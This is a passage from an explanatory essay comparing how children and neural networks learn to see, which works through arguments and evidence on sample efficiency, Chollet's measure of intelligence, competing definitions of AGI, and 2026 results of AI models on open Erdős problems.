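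The team trained three types of network from scratch on each set, then tested them on objects and animals that were in neither. Every type did better after training on the lumpy set. The average advantage was about 3.8, presumably in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 4.8. The effect is small, but more variety is usually expected to improve generalisation, and here less variety worked at least as well.

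The experiment does not show why. The researchers point out that they have not separated the effect of seeing one object very often from the effect of seeing it in many ways. In the computer-generated sets, even the uniform version had about a hundred views of each object, so that comparison mainly tests unequal frequency. The new test items were also in the same medium as the training pictures. Knowing how one cup varies may help a learner recognize another cup, but its effect on recognizing a drawing of a cup remains untested, as does the effect on infants.

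### Training that imitates infant sight

Head-camera video is as sharp and colourful as any other video, but an infant's sight is not. Newborns see a blurred world with weak contrast and little colour, and all three improve at different rates. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of this development from birth to the age of 25 and applied them to ordinary labelled photographs. As training proceeds, the simulated age rises and the pictures become clearer. For colour, they mix a grey and a coloured version of each picture:

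picture at age t = (1 − S) × grey version + S × coloured version

where S is the sensitivity to colour at that age, from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult. They imitate poor acuity by blurring the picture. For contrast, they split the picture into patterns of fine and coarse detail and delete those too faint to detect at that age.

The researchers chose three settings for the strength and pace of these changes. For a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs, the table shows shape bias on pictures with conflicting cues and accuracy on undistorted photographs.

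| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34% | 63.0% |
| Infant-like, tuned for accuracy | 70% | 65.0% |
| Infant-like, balanced | 83% | about 58.7% |
| Infant-like, tuned for shape | 90% | – |

The last of these networks falls within the range of the four- to six-year-olds. Earlier experiments had shown that blurred training pictures raise the shape bias, but contrast had a much larger effect. In a separate comparison, imitating only the development of contrast raised the bias from 34% to 73%, while imitating only acuity raised it to 41%. A network that received the same range of distortions in random order ended up with a lower shape bias, so the order mattered too.

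The training also helped with distortions it did not include. At high levels of noise or simulated bad weather, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the standard one. Lu and colleagues also tested the networks on shapes hidden in the layout of a landscape or street scene. The network tuned for shape did best, identifying 36.2% of them, compared with 8.7% for the standard network. A network trained on restyled pictures identified 14.3%, although it also has a high shape bias. The infant-like training therefore seems to do more than raise shape-bias scores. However, the main tests included no cartoons.

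This training does not reduce the number of examples a network needs. In the balanced version, one pass over the photographs represents two months, so simulating 25 years takes 150 passes. That is 225 million labelled pictures, counting repeats, which is more labels than any child receives.

*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a child's situation by training networks without labels on about 35,000 frames from one child's head camera. The frames gradually gained colour and sharpness during the first 30% of training. Throughout training, the networks also learned to represent neighbouring frames similarly, because such frames usually show the same things. The table compares this method with standard training for four networks, one for each combination of two ways of learning without labels (SimCLR and DINO) and two network designs. The researchers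 measured accuracy by fitting a simple classifier to each trained network using labelled pictures.

| Network | Child's own frames, standard → infant-like | ImageNet photographs, standard → infant-like | Shape bias, standard → infant-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ViT | 48.8 → 54.5 | 63.2 → 63.7 | 19.8 → 29.1 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 54.9 → 63.0 | 75.2 → 74.6 | 41.1 → 45.1 |
| DINO, ViT | 54.6 → 55.1 | 68.0 → 66.1 | 19.1 → 19.2 |
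| DINO, ResNet | 52.6 → 59.9 | 74.9 → 75.9 | 19.3 → 24.0 |

The infant-like networks were better than the others at recognising things in the child's own surroundings, usually by a clear margin, but about equal on ImageNet's photographs. Cai and colleagues describe these networks' shape bias as human-like, but the figures do not support this. The results on silhouettes were mixed. With only three categories to choose from, the infant-like SimCLR network with the ResNet design was right 41.1% of the time and the standard one 54.4%, but the infant-like DINO network with the ViT design beat its standard version by 11 points. One likely reason the effect was weaker than in Lu's experiments is that Cai's team did not imitate the development of contrast, which made the largest difference there. They also had far fewer pictures and calculated shape bias slightly differently.

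Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, imitated only the change from blurred to sharp sight, during the first fifth of training. This reduced errors on distorted photographs by up to 8.3% in one collection and 4.4% in another, but slightly increased errors on clear ones. They had to keep mixing in blurred pictures afterwards because the network otherwise soon lost its ability to recognise them. Children whose sight has sharpened no longer get this practice, except through their peripheral vision.

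Some medical evidence suggests that poor early sight is useful to people too. Children born with cataracts, a clouding of the lens, can have lasting trouble perceiving how the features of a face are arranged, even after surgeons remove the cataracts. These children missed the usual slow improvement from blurred to sharp vision. But they also saw very little in their first weeks or months, and that may have caused the difficulty instead.

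### What a head camera leaves out

Even the largest collections cover a tiny part of any one childhood. No child contributed more than 192 hours to the recordings Frank's team used, while a three-year-old has been awake for about 12,000 hours. When a network trained on such video does worse than a child, this difference in hours alone might explain it.

The recordings also reflect the child's choices. An infant picks up a cup, turns it over and holds it close, which produces the varied, repeated views that Ramirez and colleagues describe. A network trained on the video benefits from these choices but cannot make its own, such as turning over an object it has trouble recognizing. The infant also feels the cup's weight and hardness, which no camera records. Touch may be especially informative for telling a tiger from a toy, because a plush tiger feels like cloth even if its stripes look real.

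Adults help by naming what a child is looking at, pointing, and following the child's gaze. Toddlers who are more sensitive to such cues tend to learn words faster. In the word-learning experiment, Gemini picked out the useful utterances, which let the model learn more from a tenth of the speech. Children have to pick them out themselves, partly by working out what the speaker is attending to, which the basic model could not do.

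Finally, a child's brain is the product of evolution, and Frank and colleagues leave open whether children learn the visual skills their model lacked or partly inherit them. If a network without a particular built-in structure learns a task from a child's video, that structure is not necessary for the task, though children may still use it. If the network fails, the reason may be that it lacks inherited structure, but it also lacks touch, exploration, help from adults and the thousands of hours of the child's experience that nobody filmed.

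## What the gap implies for artificial general intelligence

Bouchard's posts of November 2025 treat the difference between how people and networks learn as a reason to think that AGI is far away. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence requires learning new concepts quickly and applying them in unfamiliar forms.
2. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, does neither.
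3. More data and computing power will not change this.
4. So present methods will not lead to AGI.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It concerns only present methods, so AGI could still arrive soon through a new one. Bouchard considers that very unlikely too, and puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

Bouchard's argument alone cannot justify putting the probability of AGI below one in a thousand unless Bouchard is nearly certain of all three premises. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 73% sure that all three are true. The remaining 27% is not the probability of AGI, because a false premise would remove only one obstacle to it.

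### Why quick learning might be essential

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argues that people learn quickly because they model the causes of what they observe, whereas most neural networks only find patterns that predict an answer. Infants already expect objects to be solid and to keep existing when out of sight, and they expect other people to have goals. Later, people combine familiar parts into new concepts and use what they learned in one task to learn the next faster.

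"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses the example of Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A network called DQN learned the game by trial and error over about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as a professional gamer had practised, and scored less than 10% of the gamer's score. Later versions reached 96%, but they also needed hundreds of hours. In an informal test, two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional's average score within 20 minutes of practice. The paper also points out that a person could switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by a tiny margin, while DQN would need retraining.

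A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of other experience to a new game, while DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agree, and reply that machines need to learn to use earlier knowledge in this way. Their paper therefore supports the first premise, at least for human-like intelligence, but not the conclusion. They expect that future networks could have the missing abilities built in or acquire them from related tasks. They also say their argument has little bearing on AI that does not try to imitate people.

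In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) goes further and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, because developers can give a system any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for other things. A chess program may have no other abilities. By the same reasoning, recognising a cartoon tiger is better evidence of general ability in a child who has seen few cartoons than in a network trained on millions.

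### Chollet's measure

In slightly simplified notation, Chollet's measure of a system's intelligence is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is how much we value reaching it.
- C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. A system that learns the task only some of the time gets less credit.
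- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is how far the solution has to go beyond what worked in training.
- P stands for priors, the part of the solution that the system already had at the start.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system received during training.

Chollet measures GD, P and E by the length of computer programs. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s given r) the length if the program can also use r. If S is the shortest program that solves the task, and T is the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training examples, then

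GD = H(S given T and the initial system) / H(S)

P = [H(S) − H(S given the initial system)] / H(S)

To calculate E, he works out how much the new data at each training step could shorten the part of S that the system still lacks, adds up these amounts, and divides the total by H(S). If a slow learner fails to absorb some information, that information counts again the next time it appears.

The table applies the formula to four imaginary systems, with made-up numbers. All four end up equally good at recognising tigers in photographs, drawings and toys.

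| System | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner, same pictures | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 0.05 |
| Engineers built the solution in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Training included every kind of picture in the test | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The slow learner gets a tenth of the quick learner's score because it needed to see the same information many times. The last system scores zero because whatever worked in training also works in the test, so it never had to generalise. CLIP's training on hundreds of millions of varied web images moves it some way towards that last system. Anyone who wants software that recognises tigers would be equally happy with all four systems, but the measure matters to someone who wants to know how a system will cope with a task its developers did not prepare it for.

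Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles as a practical substitute. He meant them to require only the knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people probably have from birth.

He does not claim that his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all the everyday notion covers. An elderly doctor who learns slowly but makes excellent diagnoses is a plausible counterexample. The first premise is therefore reasonable, but people who understand the word "intelligence" can reject it.

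### How far current systems fall short

Bouchard's main evidence for the second premise is AlphaStar, a system from Google's DeepMind that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned from 971,000 games between people and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard compares this with a professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. This deliberate exaggeration gives the professional about 23 years of practice, and AlphaStar needed about 2,600 times as much.

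The figure describes one system that learned one game mainly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), so it is not a general ratio between human and machine experience. For recognising distorted photographs, the estimates of networks' input ranged from roughly the same as children's to at least nine times as much, depending on the network and on what counts as a new image.

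Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped create AlexNet, made the same complaint about newer systems in November 2025. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". As an example, he described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared such models to a student who practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. He said he would expect a better career from a student who practised for only 100 hours and also did well.

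Sutskever knows these systems well, but he gives examples rather than measurements. He also runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, that is betting on a different approach. He objects to the current way of training neural networks but is not pessimistic about the networks themselves. When Patel suggested that one kind of learning signal might be too hard for a network to acquire, Sutskever called this a lack of faith in deep learning.

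The best evidence against the second premise is that finished models can learn from a few examples in a prompt. They have worked out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles and games, and have learned a new category from one picture and a few counterexamples. Chollet's formula can count this as quick learning even though the model first trained on a large part of the internet. If the finished model is the learner, its earlier training becomes part of its priors, but P includes only information relevant to the task. General training therefore lowers the model's score only slightly if the rule is really new. How much credit the model deserves depends on how many similar puzzles it had trained on, which developers rarely disclose.

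A model does not retain what it learns in a prompt. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) rated GPT-5 on ten mental abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They gave it 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems on the spot and 0 out of 10 for storing new information in long-term memory. Saved notes can compensate when the model needs to retain facts, but they may not work as well for a skill that takes months to acquire.

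Bouchard says that even if engineers solved the memory problem and built a system that never stopped learning, it would need far too much data for each new skill. The results with prompts count against this claim, because they show that some models need very little data for some new tasks.

The second premise, "Deep learning does neither", is also too strong about unfamiliar forms. CLIP models trained almost entirely on photographs were still nearly half as accurate on renditions as models that had also trained on renditions. It would be more accurate to say that deep learning usually needs far more data than people do to learn a skill from scratch, and often applies it less widely.

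### What evolution may have contributed

Patel asked Sutskever whether evolution might be the human counterpart of a model's initial training. A baby's brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years in which animals that saw badly tended to die young. If that counts as training, a child who recognises a tiger after seeing two or three has not learned from those examples alone.

Sutskever thinks evolution is a strong explanation for human vision, hearing and movement. He recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and seen little variety. But he doubts that evolution explains how people learn mathematics and programming. These are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them, so he thinks people must have a better general way of learning.

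This argument is good but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, including the sense of number and space that Chollet lists among our innate knowledge. Cartoons are an intermediate case, since our distant ancestors never saw one but many had to recognise an animal from its outline in poor light. The evolution reply is therefore stronger for the tiger example than for the broader argument about AGI, which also concerns skills that nobody needed until recently.

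Chollet argues that evolution can pass on only a little knowledge, and only about things that mattered for survival and stayed the same for a very long time. The human genome has about three billion letters, so at two bits each it could store at most about 750 megabytes. That is plenty of room for a good method of learning, but little for detailed knowledge of particular things.

His measure counts inherited knowledge as part of P, which lowers the score, but counts an inherited way of learning as part of intelligence itself. Comparing children with an untrained network is therefore unfair to the network if evolution gave children knowledge about objects. If it instead gave them a better way of learning, the comparison is fair, and children are more intelligent by this measure.

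The two possibilities suggest different forecasts, though neither reduces the data a network needs. If children learn quickly mainly because of inherited knowledge, a network's long training could play the role of evolution, and the network should be judged by how fast it learns afterwards. If children have a better way of learning, more training of the present kind might never produce it. Sutskever leans towards the second explanation. He sees people as proof that such learning is possible, but adds that it may be harder to copy if neurons do more computation than researchers think.

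### Whether scale can make up the difference

The third premise is partly about physical limits. Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as companies already have would take about five times the electricity the world generates in a year, and a million new data centres. His estimate holds only if chips and training methods stay about as efficient as they are now. Sutskever's forecast depends less on efficiency. He thinks models a hundred times larger in scale would be different, but that the increase would not transform what they can do.

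Supporters of scaling can reply that a system does not need to generalise well if its training covers almost everything it will be given. Broad coverage has largely worked for cartoons, since adding renditions to the training data restored most of the accuracy that CLIP models lost without them.

Coverage has to be very high, however, if a job involves many different situations. Suppose training covers a share c of them, and they arise independently. The probability that n situations in a row are all covered is

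c^n

If c is 99.9%, the chance of getting through 1,000 situations without meeting an uncovered one is 37%. If c is 99.999%, the chance is 99%. An uncovered situation does not always lead to a mistake, because networks transfer some of what they learn. People make mistakes too. But a system that does very well on a test of a few hundred questions could still meet unfamiliar situations regularly at work.

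Little data exists for some jobs. Bouchard mentions psychotherapy sessions, which therapists rarely record because of privacy, as well as confidential business negotiations and obscure factory tools that appear in few or no videos. Developers could pay people to make recordings, or use simulations. A simulated game of StarCraft is as good as a real one, but a simulated patient may behave quite differently from a real patient.

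Bouchard adds that AI systems cannot learn from video as well as they can from text. The network that learned to outline and track objects from children's head-camera recordings is some progress on this problem, though it did not learn the objects' names.

A system can also be very inefficient to train and very capable afterwards. AlphaStar's training took 60,000 years of play, far more than one person could play, but a developer has to train a system only once and can then copy it. If a million people each used a copy, the training would come to about 22 days per copy. Patel points out that copies doing different jobs could also pool what they learn, while people cannot merge their minds.

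Copying a trained system spreads the cost of training only while the task stays the same. Bouchard expects that AlphaStar might beat a professional in a five-game match but would lose a hundred-game match over a month, because the professional would learn to exploit its habits. The evidence is anecdotal. Some leading players suspected that AlphaStar's results stopped improving because it kept meeting the same few opponents. Bouchard considers the ability to adjust when the task changes part of having a skill, and says nearly every occupation involves such changes.

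How much this matters depends on how often work changes in ways that developers cannot handle by retraining and users cannot explain in a prompt. Unlike AlphaStar, a language model can read a description of last month's new strategies. But a description would not always be enough, and after a sudden change nobody may have written one. Neither Bouchard nor the people who expect scaling to succeed have a measurement of how common such changes are. The third premise is therefore plausible for jobs with little data and rapid change, but doubtful for well-documented, fairly stable jobs.

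### Solving open problems in mathematics

One of Bouchard's claims was specific enough to check. In November 2025, Bouchard asked why language models had generated trillions of words without producing a single correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and doubted that a millionfold increase in data and computing power would change that.

People had good reason to be sceptical at the time. A month earlier, OpenAI's vice president of science had claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had found solutions already in the literature.

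The evidence from 2026 is much better. By the start of August, OpenAI had published ten mathematical results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. None of the results had been peer-reviewed when SiliconANGLE reported them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then set up a test that did count the failures. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open, looking for interesting and difficult ones (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof.

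Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of five models, each given one attempt per problem with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied software, Astra solved five at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, with or without AI. Many of those solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

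So language models have now produced correct new ideas. Nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 problems when these models were trained, so Astra cannot have memorised the answers. It may have combined methods from its offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but mathematicians also combine methods from earlier papers.

We can learn almost nothing about sample efficiency from these results. In Chollet's terms, the generalisation difficulty (GD) was above zero, because the proofs went beyond the training data. But the model's priors and experience (P + E) are unknown, and could be very large for a model trained on much of the world's mathematical writing. A human mathematician reads only a tiny fraction of that literature before proving something new. The low score also doesn't show that Astra generalises worse than people, since no person had solved these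 problems either.

Mathematics also suits current methods unusually well, because developers have plenty of text to train on and a program can check every proof. In the scored run, Astra worked on one problem for 15 hours and another for 16 before producing a proof that passed. A therapist or negotiator has no such checker and often gets only one attempt. Bouchard's broader claim about jobs with little data therefore remains open, even though the claim about new ideas has failed.

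### How the answer depends on the definition of AGI

Bouchard's definition of AGI makes the first premise true almost by definition, because it requires a system to learn as competently as a person. OpenAI's charter instead describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that learns slowly could meet that description if most such work were stable and well documented.

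Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching or exceeding the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities, drawn from the theory of intelligence behind most modern IQ tests, and give each up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. The score doesn't depend on how much data a system was trained on, so a network that needed a million pictures of tigers to recognize one would lose no points for it. But the system does have to work out rules from limited feedback and remember new information later, so the definition requires quick learning after training even though it doesn't require efficient training.

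It also prevents a system from making up for a weakness in one area with strengths in others, because only a score of 100 counts as AGI. The total can still make a system look closer to AGI than it is. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that a person with an extreme deficiency in one mental faculty usually has serious trouble functioning, and compares different ways of averaging the scores. The ordinary average of GPT-5's scores is 57%, but the geometric average, which multiplies the scores together, is zero because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

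*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the same definition does not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. The scores are also for systems from 2025 and earlier, and GPT-6 Astra might do considerably better.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people do not have general intelligence. In their view, evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and we seem general to ourselves only because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history but plays far worse than an ordinary chess program.

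Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. That is true, but the chess example does not support their conclusion well. Carlsen learned a game that evolution never prepared him for, and a learner can be general without being the best at anything.

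Goldfeder and his co-authors, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, propose aiming instead for a system that can learn to exceed people at any important task. They would measure progress by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. Their proposal keeps the first premise but drops the human standard, so a child's ability to recognise cartoons would be one specialised skill among many. Sutskever's position is similar. He says a person "is not an AGI" because each of us lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continuing to learn. He envisions a system like an extremely able 15-year-old who could learn any job.

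Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments. They see it as a matter of degree, with no single correct way to combine all the goals and environments into one score. They expect AI systems to have an unfamiliar mixture of abilities, with superhuman results in some areas and errors in others that few people would make. On this view, an obvious mistake, such as missing a cartoon tiger, does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, nor does an excellent result on one kind of task, such as solving an Erdős problem, prove that it has it.

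Their argument works less well against Bouchard's main concern, slow learning. Slow learning would hold a system back in every environment that differs from its training, unlike a single odd mistake such as calling a cartoon tiger a zebra. A system that could not adapt at all would have less general intelligence by their definition too, and how much less would depend on how often the goals and environments we care about change.
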